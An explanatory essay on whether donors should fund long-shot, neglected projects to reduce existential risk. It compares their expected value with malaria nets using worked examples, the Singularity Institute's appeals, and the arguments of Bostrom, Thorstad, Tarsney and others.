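# Whether to fund an unlikely project against existential risk when no one else is working on it

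## The argument and the terms it uses

Some projects that might reduce the risk of human extinction have a small or unknown chance of success, and no one is working on them. A donor usually cannot start such a project herself, since she may lack the training or the time. Should she pay someone else to try it, or spend the money on mosquito nets, which have a strong record of saving children from malaria?

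According to one argument, a donor should fund an unlikely project against existential risk when no one else is working on it, unless she knows that its chance of success is negligible. The argument belongs partly to ethics, since it concerns how to weigh reliably saving a few people against a slight chance of saving a vast number, and partly to decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Donors and charity evaluators debated it mostly in connection with the Singularity Institute, a small charity that wanted to make sure that a future artificial intelligence more capable than people would not destroy them. The same reasoning would apply to a search for dark comets or a shelter stocked against a plague, provided that nobody else was doing that work.

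### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically losing humanity's potential. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would pose such a risk, and so would a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed few people. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild.

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a lifeboat has a 10 per cent chance of saving fifty stranded sailors and will otherwise save no one. Sending it saves five lives in expectation (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0). If the same boat could instead save three other sailors for certain, someone who goes by expected value would still send it to the fifty, despite the 90 per cent chance of saving no one.

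The counterfactual is what would have happened without the gift or the project. If the government was going to dig a village's well next year anyway, a charity that digs it now has given the village only one extra year of clean water.

Two probabilities are easy to confuse. The project's chance is the probability that the project, if fully funded, achieves its aim. The donation's chance is the probability that one particular gift makes the difference between success and failure. Suppose a vaccine programme needs $10 million and would then have a 1-in-50 chance of producing a vaccine, which is the project's chance. A $100 gift covers a hundred-thousandth of the budget, so if every dollar contributes equally, the donation's chance is 1 in 5 million. An objection that "the chance is tiny" is therefore unclear unless the speaker says which chance they mean.

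A chance is negligible if it is so low that a reasonable person may ignore it when making a decision. For example, people don't wear helmets to protect themselves from meteorites. People disagree about how low a chance must be to count as negligible, and some deny that there is any such threshold.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Critics of the argument usually reach for one of two thought experiments, and they often mix them up.

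Pascal's wager dates from the seventeenth century, when the mathematician Blaise Pascal, in *The Wager*, treated belief in God as a bet. He thought that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that everyone has to live as if God does or does not. Someone who bets on God risks something finite, roughly the pleasures of a worldly life, for a chance at infinite happiness. An infinite gain multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite loss can outweigh it. By this reasoning, a person who gives God's existence one chance in a billion should go to Mass as faithfully as a person who gives it one in two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three arguments for the wager in Pascal's text and records a dispute over whether "wagering" means believing or only trying to believe. Later writers mostly adopted the idea that the size of the probability doesn't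 matter, as long as it is above zero.

Pascal's mugging involves stakes that are huge but finite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, invented it in a 2007 blog post, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a fictional dialogue in 2009. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* describes a stranger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you give him five dollars. Suppose you think there is a one in a trillion trillion (10⁻²⁴) chance that he is able and willing to do it, and he names 10³⁰ victims. The expected loss from refusing is then 10⁻²⁴ × 10³⁰, or a million lives, against five dollars. If you think the chance is smaller, he can name a bigger number. Expected value reasoning therefore implies that you should pay, which nearly everyone finds absurd. Yudkowsky meant the case as a puzzle about how to reason, and has since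 said he thinks paying is a mistake.

An appeal for an unlikely project resembles the mugger's offer in one respect: it multiplies a low probability by a very large stake. But a mugger has no evidence and can raise the stake at will, whereas a project has a plan that outsiders can inspect and can save no more living people than there are, though counting future generations raises that limit a great deal. *Pascal's mugging* likens the case for reducing existential risk to the case for voting, which people do even though one ballot almost never decides anything. It also warns against calling every high-stakes case a mugging regardless of the probability. That seems right for a risk of several per cent and a promising way to lower it. If the project's own chance of success is one in a million, the comparison with voting needs more defence, because an election will certainly produce a winner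 and the project will probably produce nothing.

### Five premises and a conclusion

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Success would be enormously valuable.
2. The project's chance is not known to be negligible.
3. No one else is working on it, so without new effort the chance of success is about zero.
4. People who cannot start the project can pay someone who can.
5. One should choose the option with the higher expected value.

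Therefore, people who cannot start the project should pay someone who can.

Premises 1 and 2 work together because even a poor chance of success is worth something when the payoff is huge. But a donor cannot claim credit for a chance that would exist without her. The argument therefore gives weight to neglectedness, meaning how few people and how little money already go to a problem. If nobody else is working on the project, any chance of success the new money creates is one that would not otherwise exist. Most giving instead adds to what others have already given. Someone who gives a thousand dollars to cancer research, on which others have already spent billions, has to ask how much difference the extra thousand makes.

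Premise 4 extends the point from people who could do the work to people who could only fund it. It assumes slightly more than it seems to, because money helps only if someone competent will accept it and do the work. Premise 5 links the numbers to a recommendation.

Evidence could overturn premises 2, 3 and 4 for any given project. For example, an engineer might show that the device cannot work, or someone might find a rival team in another country. Premise 5 is a principle about how to choose, so no experiment could refute it. Premise 1 combines a factual question about how many people an extinction would kill with a value question about how much it matters that later generations would never live.

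None of the five premises rules out the possibility that the project makes matters worse. Expected value includes bad outcomes as well as good ones, so the argument as stated assumes that a failed project costs only the money spent on it.

### The Singularity Institute's appeals

Most of these premises appeared, one or two at a time, in the fundraising and recruiting of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) between about 2009 and 2013.

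The Singularity Institute sought volunteers as well as money. From June 2009 it hosted them for between a week and three months, and covered their flights, rooms and meals. *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), a recruiting post for the scheme, described the institute's task as averting human extinction. It acknowledged that others were working on this too, but said that "the total set is frighteningly small" and that, with so few people involved, a newcomer could plausibly change the outcome. This is premise 3, the claim that the field is all but empty, addressed to potential volunteers.

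A sceptical reader asked in the comments for a defence of the claims that the institute could be confident of doing any good at all and that this good outweighed what the same resources could achieve in the present. Another commenter replied that no one could promise success, and that the important questions were whether unfriendly AI threatened humanity and whether anybody else was tackling it even semi-competently. If the threat was real, he asked, "then who else is there?" He accepted that the institute's efforts might not be enough, but said that somebody had to take responsibility and no one else came close. This answers the sceptic only in part, because a donor who knows that no one else is working on the problem can infer that her money will not duplicate anyone's work, but not that the work will succeed.

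The institute's appeals for money relied on premises 4 and 5. In the winter of 2010–11, two donors offered to match every gift to the institute, up to $125,000. The announcement, *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, was addressed to people interested in "optimal philanthropy", which it defined as getting the most expected future benefit to humanity out of each charitable dollar. One donor, Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian founder of Skype, gave neglect (premise 4) as his reason. He had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously as the institute did, so he would support one in California, ten time zones away. The institute ran a similar appeal for the same sum in 2011, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*.

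By 2012 some people were making a blunter argument than any of these, that the institute would probably fail but deserved the money anyway. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, an organisation that rates charities by how much good they do per dollar, rejected it in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He described as common the argument that even a small chance of the institute's being right was reason enough to support it. He added that the institute's own representatives did not want support on those terms, and asked for it only if their arguments were strong and their organisation worked well. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, the institute's executive director kept to the language of the appeals and called the institute "an important target of optimal philanthropy".

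Yudkowsky came closest to stating the whole argument in 2013, in the comments on *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a long reply to Karnofsky's warning that donors should not take rough estimates of expected value literally. A commenter had accused the institute's supporters of relying on a 1-in-2,000 chance of saving the world. Yudkowsky would not defend those odds. He wrote that he did not take up long-term projects with odds like that, and that there ought to be at least one effort against existential risk with better odds. If there was none, the reader ought to start one. A reader who knew he could not start one ought to give money to anybody launching a new project whose chance was not known to be so small. Yudkowsky added that if an approach had a serious chance of saving the world, humanity should be putting a great deal of effort into it, and that if nobody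 was, the reader should put in more.

Yudkowsky's version includes premises 2, 3 and 4, along with a limit that people who repeat the argument tend to leave out. He considered even a one in 2,000 chance "negligible", not just chances as small as one in a trillion.

Similar appeals continue. Forethought, a research organisation, asks for donations partly by arguing that research into very neglected and important topics has a surprisingly strong track record, citing early work on existential risk by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others. This is a safer basis for an appeal than a small chance of success alone, because readers can check a track record.

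### A worked example

Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of lowering the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage point, say from 5.0 to 4.9 per cent. No one else will attempt it.

If the project succeeds, it removes a one-in-a-thousand chance that everybody dies. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that is worth 0.001 × 8.2 billion, or 8.2 million lives in expectation. But success itself has only one chance in a thousand. So:

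1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 8.2 billion = 8,200 expected lives

Divide $1 million by 8,200 and each expected life costs about $120.

The sum includes only people alive today and gives equal weight to the deaths of a ninety-year-old and an infant. It is also based on extinction happening when the population is roughly what it is now. Including future generations would make the cost per life far lower.

A round $5,000 per life saved is a fair benchmark for the alternative use of the money. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives an average cost of $5,500 per life saved for the mosquito nets that GiveWell funded through the Against Malaria Foundation in 2022–2024. GiveWell also estimates that the more than $1.45 billion it directed to all its current top charities from 2009 to 2024 will save about 340,000 lives, which works out at roughly $4,300 each. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Can Bill Gates Save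 A Life for Under $2,000?* gives GiveWell's range as $3,500 to $5,500 and quotes Gates as saying that his foundation normally pays $2,000 or $3,000.

At $5,000 a life, $1 million spent on nets saves 200 people. The unlikely project matches that when its chance of success, multiplied by 8.2 million, comes to 200:

200 / 8,200,000 = 1 in 41,000

The project does more expected good than the nets only if its chance of success is higher than that. This break-even point shifts slightly with the cost of saving a life elsewhere.

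| Cost of saving a life elsewhere | Lives that $1 million saves there | Project's chance at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 500 | 1 in 16,400 |
| $3,500 | 286 | 1 in 28,700 |
| $4,300 | 233 | 1 in 35,000 |
| $5,000 | 200 | 1 in 41,000 |
| $5,500 | 182 | 1 in 45,100 |

At the assumed 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the project beats the $5,000 benchmark by a factor of 41. That margin leaves less room for error than it seems to, because two of the inputs are guesses: the chance that the project succeeds, and the 0.1 percentage point that success would take off the risk. If each is ten times too high, the project saves 82 expected lives at about $12,200 each, and the donor would have done better to buy nets. Errors that large in both guesses would not be surprising when the subject is a technology or a disaster that nobody has yet seen.

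Few donors have a million dollars to give, but the cost per life is the same for smaller gifts if each dollar adds equally to the project's prospects. Someone who gives $100 pays for a ten-thousandth of the project, so her chance of making the difference is a ten-thousandth of the whole project's chance, or 1 in 10 million. Her gift saves 0.82 of a life in expectation, again at about $120 per life.

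Yudkowsky's limit of 1 in 2,000 applies to the chance of saving the world. The project's 1-in-1,000 chance of achieving its aim is twice that limit, but the chance that it succeeds and thereby prevents an extinction that would otherwise have happened is one in a million, or 1/500 of the limit. Yudkowsky, who came closest to stating the argument, would therefore reject the project by his own standard, even though it easily passes premise 5, with an expected value about forty times that of nets.

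### What "not known to be negligible" requires

Premise 2 is deliberately weak. It says only that the chance is *not known to be negligible*, which can be true simply because nobody has examined it. The stronger claim, that the chance is *known not to be negligible*, requires that someone has examined it and found it worth acting on. A proposal that sits unread in a sealed envelope meets only the weaker condition.

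The difference determines who has the burden of proof. On Yudkowsky's wording, the project gets the money unless somebody shows that its chance of success is too small. Three years earlier, Karnofsky had put the burden on the project's supporters. In an August 2010 comment on the GiveWell blog, he wrote that he had discussed many ideas for tackling existential risks directly and was not convinced that any of them had a "non-negligible positive expected impact on survival". He treated his lack of conviction as a reason not to fund them, though he did not claim to know that they were worthless.

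There is also a gap between premise 2 and premise 5. Calculating expected value requires a numerical probability, which "not known to be negligible" does not provide. A donor can supply one only by assigning probabilities to the possibilities she is unsure about. Suppose she thinks there is a 1-in-10 chance that the project's backers are right that it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, and a 9-in-10 chance that it has no hope of success. For her, the project's overall chance is then 1 in 10,000, and it is still four times as cost-effective as nets at $5,000 a life. If she gives the backers only a 1-in-100 chance of being right, the overall chance falls to 1 in 100,000 and the nets are more cost-effective. In both cases she could truthfully say that she did not know the chance to be negligible, so the phrase is enough to justify considering a project but not to settle whether to fund it.

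### Worth funding, best, or required

"She should pay for it" can mean at least three things. It may mean that the project's expected good justifies its cost, that the project is the best use of the money, or that she has a duty to pay.

The worked example supports the weakest of these and a little more, since it shows one project beating one rival, mosquito nets. It doesn't show whether another project against extinction, with a 1 in 100 chance of success instead of 1 in 1,000, would beat both. In the same 2010 comment, Karnofsky saw an enormous gap between the general case for reducing existential risk and the claim that charities working on it were "the best ones to support", and he complained that people jumped too quickly from the first to the second.

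The same distinction came up among donors to the institute. One commenter on the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* noted that, on a view popular among readers there, an effective giver finds the single best charity and gives it everything, so the only sensible gifts to the institute were "nothing or everything". Another replied with an example. If charity A produces two units of good per pound and charity B produces one, £100 does the most good at A, but a pound given to B still produces a unit of good, so a gift can be worth making even if it isn't the best one available.

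A duty is harder to establish, and the same discussion suggests why. One donor announced a gift of $2,700, the entire balance of his bank account, and others argued over whether everyone should do likewise. Someone calculated the expected value for an imaginary giver with a 3 per cent risk of losing his job within the year. He scored the gift at 27 units of good if the man kept his job and the hardship at minus 300 if he lost it, which made the gift worth 17.19 in expectation (0.97 × 27 − 0.03 × 300). Keeping the savings scored 0.97. Critics replied that the result depended on the units he had picked, and that most people would rate eviction and ruined credit as far worse than minus 300. One added that altruists have to look after themselves to keep giving. The actual donor had stocks and bonds, a secure job and relatives who would help him.

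The disagreement depends on what "should" means in premise 5. If it means that a donor has a duty to choose whatever has the highest expected value, there is no obvious point at which she may stop giving before her money runs out. At $120 a life, nearly everything that people in rich countries spend on themselves would be wrong. But "should" could instead express a judgement about which option is better, without requiring the donor to choose it. She could then accept every figure in the worked example, give $100, and spend the rest on her own children without doing anything wrong. Yudkowsky wrote "ought", which suggests something stronger than a recommendation, but the arithmetic is the same on either reading, so it gives no reason to prefer one.

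## How much a success would be worth

The worked example valued the prevention of extinction at 8.2 billion lives, the number of people alive today. Most people who find the argument compelling have a far larger number in mind, because they also count everyone who would live later if humanity survived. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the difference by comparing a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. David Thorstad recounts the comparison in a *Guest Post* on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. At today's population, the second war kills only 82 million more people than the first. Parfit still thought it far worse, because survivors of the first war could rebuild.

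### Bostrom's figures

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people an advanced civilisation could support if it settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that the supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around each star, it would hold 10²³ people at once. He also considered minds run on computers. One star might power 10⁴² operations a second and a human brain might need 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. On these assumptions, each century of delay in settling the supercluster would lose about 10³⁸ potential lives, or 10²⁹ a second. Counting only biological humans, the loss would still be more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

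Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters far more than speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a minute share of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. By his reckoning, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, since one per cent of a billion years is ten million. He concluded that anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing can follow the simpler rule "Minimize existential risk!"

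In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom gave a deliberately low estimate of the number of future lives and a very high one. The low estimate is 10¹⁶ lives, which assumes that Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years and that each of them lives for a century. On that estimate, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. The high estimate, which includes simulated minds across the reachable universe, is 10⁵² lives.

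If 10⁵² lives are at stake, almost any chance of success seems enough to justify funding a project. To match the 200 lives that nets would save, a million-dollar project would need only a 1 in 5 × 10⁴⁹ chance of preventing extinction, which is about the chance of tossing 165 heads in a row. It is hard to name an activity, however silly, that we could confidently say has a lower chance of preventing extinction, or of causing it, so a number this large doesn't help us choose between projects. People still argue from it. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who invokes 10⁵² happy people and describes the expected value of reducing existential risk as "extremely massive".

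Bostrom's conclusion also assumes that future lives would be worth living, and that a person's welfare counts no less because many others exist or because the person lives later. Some people deny that a life that never begins is a loss. Thorstad's objection is aimed at people who accept Bostrom's views on all these points.

### What one safer century is worth

Bostrom calculates as if humanity had to survive only once to secure its whole future. But people who survive this century will then have to survive the next one. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) works out what difference this makes, using a simple model that he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord and to Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing of value happens after an extinction.

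Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − r, through two centuries with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20 per cent, the series begins 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and adds up to 4, so the whole future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1 per cent, the future is worth 999 centuries.

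Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. Surviving it secures this century's value, v, plus the expected value of everything afterwards, v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r.
3. The project's gain is the extra chance multiplied by what survival secures: f × r × v/r = f × v.

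The gain doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20 per cent risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of securing five centuries, and halving a 2 per cent risk adds one percentage point to the chance of securing fifty centuries. Each is worth half a century. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk (f = 1) would gain only one century's value. Harris explains in *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's argument, that if the risk is high, humanity probably won't last long anyway, and if it is low, there is little risk to remove.

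This result differs from Bostrom's because the two rest on different assumptions about later centuries. If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century, humanity's chance of lasting even a hundred centuries is about 2 in 10 billion. Bostrom's low figure depends on humanity lasting ten million centuries. For even a 1 in 100 million chance of that, the risk would have to stay below about 2 in a million per century. Thorstad argues in another paper, according to a *Summary* of it, that the leading models of existential risk leave out important parameters and so make reducing the risk look many orders of magnitude more valuable than it is.

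Thorstad's limit is still high. Success in the worked example lowers the risk from 5.0 to 4.9 per cent, so f is 2 per cent. A century with 8.2 billion people always alive contains about 12 billion lives of seventy years each. If the risk stays at 5 per cent in every later century, success is worth 2 per cent of 12 billion, or 240 million lives. The table shows how likely success would have to be for the million-dollar project to match nets at $5,000 a life.

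| Lives that count | Value of lowering the risk by 0.1 point | Project's chance at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8.2 million lives | 1 in 41,000 |
| Thorstad's simple model, 5% risk per century | 240 million lives | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Bostrom's low figure, 10¹⁶ | 10¹³ lives | 1 in 50 billion |
| Bostrom's high figure, 10⁵² | 10⁴⁹ lives | 1 in 5 × 10⁴⁶ |

A project with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success passes on every row, and it does about thirty times better under Thorstad's model than it did when only the living counted. His model therefore undermines the claim that the odds hardly matter, but not the case for a project with reasonable odds. Thorstad gives the example of an action that lowers the risk of extinction this century by one trillionth. It gains at most a trillionth of a century, or roughly a hundredth of a life on the figures above, so lifting a few people out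 of poverty might well do more good.

### Higher risk, lower value

In Thorstad's model, a high estimate of existential risk doesn't help the case for funding work to reduce it, and can weaken that case. If a project removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk, its value is that reduction multiplied by v/r, so a higher r makes it worth less. Removing 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2 per cent and a two-hundredth of a century when it is 20 per cent. Yet people who seek money for this work tend to stress how high the risk is. Ord put it at one in six by 2100, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median of 19 per cent for human extinction by the same date.

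The model is crude, and Thorstad loosens it in several ways. Later centuries may be worth more than this one, because more people may be alive and they may live better. If value grows in a straight line (v, 2v, 3v and so on), cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r. If it grows with the square of time (v, 4v, 9v), the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². For a project that removes a tenth of this century's risk, the values in centuries are:

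| Risk per century | Constant value | Straight-line growth | Growth with the square of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |
| 0.02% | 0.1 | 500 | about 5 million |

The values are astronomical only in the rows where humanity is already fairly safe. A project might lower the risk in every later century as well as this one, which raises its value to f/(1 − f) × v/r. At a 20 per cent risk per century, removing a tenth of the danger for ever is worth five-ninths of a century. Removing nine-tenths of it for ever is worth 45 centuries, but no known project could do that.

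### The time of perils

Someone who believes that present risk is high can still conclude that a success would be enormously valuable if they assume that the danger is temporary. On this view, which people often trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan, technology has advanced faster than humanity's ability to handle it, but the risk will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis.

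Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in each of the next two centuries and 0.1 per cent in every century after that. Reaching safety is then worth 999 centuries. Without the project, humanity's chance of reaching it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. If the project cuts the first century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, the chance rises to 0.82 × 0.8, or 65.6 per cent. The extra 1.6 percentage points are worth 1.6 per cent of 999 centuries, or about 16 centuries, whereas the same cut under constant risk was worth a tenth of a century.

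For a dangerous period of *N* centuries, the gain is:

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V(safe)

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and can never exceed v. The second is the added chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad's revised version of the paper, gives these values in centuries for a project that removes a tenth of a 20 per cent risk:

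| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad's text gives the figure of 160 for a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but his formula gives 16. The values are large only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first person should spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but the second has almost no chance of surviving the year and would do better to enjoy the time left.

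Thorstad's basic doubt about the hypothesis is that people who think the risk is high mostly blame powerful new technology, and technology will probably become more powerful still. They need a reason to expect that humanity will soon learn to control it, and he examines three possible reasons.

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser. Ord compared it to an adolescent who may yet acquire patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would cut the risk so far and so fast. A country with 5 per cent of the world's population already has reason to protect that 5 per cent, so merging every country into one would multiply its stake in preventing a catastrophe by twenty at most. That would help, but the hypothesis needs the risk to fall a hundredfold or more. As for patience, voters may well throw out a government that is much more patient than they are.

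In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model that Thorstad considers the best argument for the hypothesis. Some economists think that pollution rises while a country is getting rich and falls once its people are rich enough to prioritise clean air. Aschenbrenner applied this idea to extinction. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a society that spends its resources optimally moves workers and research into safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas most of the risks people fear come from technology. Safety research can also create danger, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could be used to direct one towards it. Ord himself thinks that developing such devices would be a bad idea. Real societies also don't spend optimally, because each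 country would prefer that others pay for global safety.

Third, people may settle other planets, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. This would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, and all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000. A settlement on Mars would offer less protection against an engineered plague or a hostile AI that had already taken over Earth. Settling other star systems might give real protection, but not for many thousands of years, and humanity probably wouldn't survive a time of perils that long.

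These replies weaken the hypothesis without refuting it. Thorstad leaves out the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by giving a single authority the power to manage every other risk, because he thinks it raises too many questions to settle in one paper. His doubts also depend on what level of risk one treats as normal. People have existed for about 3,000 centuries, and they could not have survived that long with a risk anywhere near 20 per cent a century. A high risk now is therefore the exception, and a return to low risk may be no stranger than continued high risk.

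The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Reflective Altruism also quotes, gives a different reply. He argues that the hypothesis doesn't have to be likely, because even a 1 per cent chance of it would keep the expected stakes very high. One per cent of 160 centuries is 1.6 centuries, which is sixteen times the value of the same cut under constant risk but far below Bostrom's astronomical scale. To reach that scale, Yetter-Chappell also needs some credence in a later risk far below 0.01 per cent, or in enormous growth. Thorstad complains that defenders of such numbers assume them without supporting them.

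### Whether anyone can foresee effects so far away

Even if the future is very large, a donor may be unable to predict how her money will affect it. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines this objection to longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how they might affect the very long-run future. He notes that political and economic experts often forecast little better than chance, and do worse the further ahead they look. He adds that small differences can have huge effects in a complex system, and that history offers hardly any examples of people who correctly foresaw the results of their actions centuries later. The evidence is also thin, he notes, because nobody has a collection of forecasts that looked more than a century ahead.

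A blunter version of the objection is that nobody can predict anything beyond a few decades, so calculations about distant generations are worthless. By that standard, economists who study global warming would have to abandon much of their work, because they routinely make assumptions about technology and growth ninety or more years ahead. This reply helps defend forecasts about the next century or two, but not about the next million years.

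A better reply from defenders of work on extinction is that they don't need to forecast much. A donor who wants people to exist in the thirtieth century has to know only that extinction is permanent and that life then would be worth living, whereas one who wants to improve that century's laws has to know which laws will last and what they will do. Tarsney's test case is therefore a favourable one for longtermism. He compares $1 million for public health, which he expects to buy 10,000 years of healthy life, with $1 million for preventing existential catastrophes, for example through research on pandemics. He ignores any benefit of the second grant in the next thousand years.

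Tarsney then allows for later events that would cancel the benefit. Humanity might survive this century because of the grant and destroy itself in a war 5,000 years later. Or, had humanity died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere, making extinction less bad than it seemed. If such events have a 1 per cent chance of occurring in each century, the benefit lasts about a hundred centuries on average, however long the universe lasts. Later wars and plagues limit the benefit in the same way as the constant risk in Thorstad's model, and Tarsney adds the possibility of a replacement species.

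Tarsney models one future in which people spread among the stars and another in which they stay on Earth, and he allows for uncertainty about which is right. For someone who simply maximises expected value, the case for the long-term grant looks robust. But on some views of the world that Tarsney finds plausible, the grant comes out ahead only because of minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits. Whether a donor should act on such probabilities is a question about premise 5, which better forecasting would not settle.

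### If only people now alive count

A donor can avoid all these disputes by leaving out future generations, as Bostrom did in one part of *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, which put it in the same range as world poverty and disease. For someone who cares only about existing people, he wrote, reducing the risk was "very important but not completely dominating". But he added that if some people now alive might survive long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, they too have an astronomical amount to gain. They would then want technology to arrive quickly as well as safely, because they would miss out if they died of old age first.

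Setting that complication aside, we can use Bostrom's figure of 40 years to correct the worked example, which counted every death equally. At 40 years each, the project's 8,200 expected lives come to 328,000 years of life, while the 200 children saved by nets might gain 60 years each, or 12,000 in total. The project now beats the nets by a factor of 27 instead of 41, and it needs at least a 1 in 27,000 chance of success to match them.

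Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published a fuller calculation by Laura Duffy in 2023. She counted only the people who will live over the next 120 to 180 years. She modelled twelve possible outcomes of a $100 million effort against existential risk, and measured the results in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of risk removed per billion dollars. Malaria nets saved about 19 years of healthy life per $1,000. In her most cautious scenario, the effort removed 0.2 basis points and saved 13 years per $1,000, fewer than nets. At 0.3 basis points it saved 47 years, and at about 1.5 it did ten times as much good as nets.

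The worked example's break-even point, 0.24 basis points per billion dollars, falls between Duffy's two lowest scenarios, so the two calculations agree fairly well. But at the example's assumed chance of 1 in 1,000, the project removes 10 basis points per billion dollars, more than the 7.2 removed in the best scenario that Duffy did not class as implausible. The forty-fold advantage over nets was therefore generous to the project, and a donor who relied on Duffy's more cautious scenarios would find a modest advantage or none. Duffy also cites an estimate by Eli Lifland that work on existential and other global catastrophic risks saves present lives at $125 to $1,250 each, which is cheaper than nets. But Lifland thought that ranking this work above every other cause probably required counting future people to some extent.

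Thorstad accepts that some projects may be worth funding for the sake of people alive today alone, and says his arguments do little to challenge them. Such a project has to protect a large share of the people now living from something that could plausibly happen in their lifetimes, and it has to be worth its cost even if the estimated chance is several times too high. An effort to detect new pathogens early could qualify, and it would also save lives in epidemics that fall well short of causing extinction. A shelter in which a few people could survive a plague and rebuild would not qualify. If it cost $10 million and held 1,000 people, each life saved would cost $10,000 even if the plague were certain to come, and $200,000 if the chance were 5 per cent. Nearly all of the shelter's value lies in the descendants of the people inside, so a donor who doesn't count future generations should buy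 bed nets instead.

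## Which chance has to be more than negligible

Premise 2 is that nobody knows that the project's chance of success is negligible. People who argue about it often have some other probability in mind. A defender of the worked example might correctly say that the chance is 5 per cent, meaning the chance of human extinction, while a critic might correctly say that it is one in ten billion, meaning the chance that a $100 gift prevents extinction.

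In that example the project costs $1 million and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of lowering the risk of extinction from 5.0 to 4.9 per cent. The chances come out as follows:

| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| Humanity goes extinct if nobody funds the project | 1 in 20 |
| The project, fully funded, achieves its aim | 1 in 1,000 |
| The project prevents an extinction that would otherwise have happened | 1 in 1 million |
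| A $100 gift decides whether the project achieves its aim | 1 in 10 million |
| A $100 gift prevents an extinction | 1 in 10 billion |

A higher risk of catastrophe doesn't by itself improve the other figures. If the risk were 50 per cent and success lowered it to 49.9, the gift would still have a one in ten billion chance of preventing extinction. A project could reduce a high risk by more, but someone still has to show that it would.

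### When the danger is likely but the rescue is not

A common reply to people who call work on AI safety a Pascal's wager is that the danger is not improbable. The blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes this argument. Its author asked people in the field how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade, and they gave figures like 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. The author's own guess was about 1 per cent, which is roughly the share of people with red hair and not an extremely small probability. A reader who works in AI safety answered that the risk may be substantial, but a typical person's power to change it is vanishingly small.

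The post was partly an argument for regulation, and the reply mostly works for that purpose. A government can forbid a dangerous technology, so if the danger is likely, it probably has a fair chance of averting it. A donor with $100 doesn't have that power, so she needs a further reason to think her money would help.

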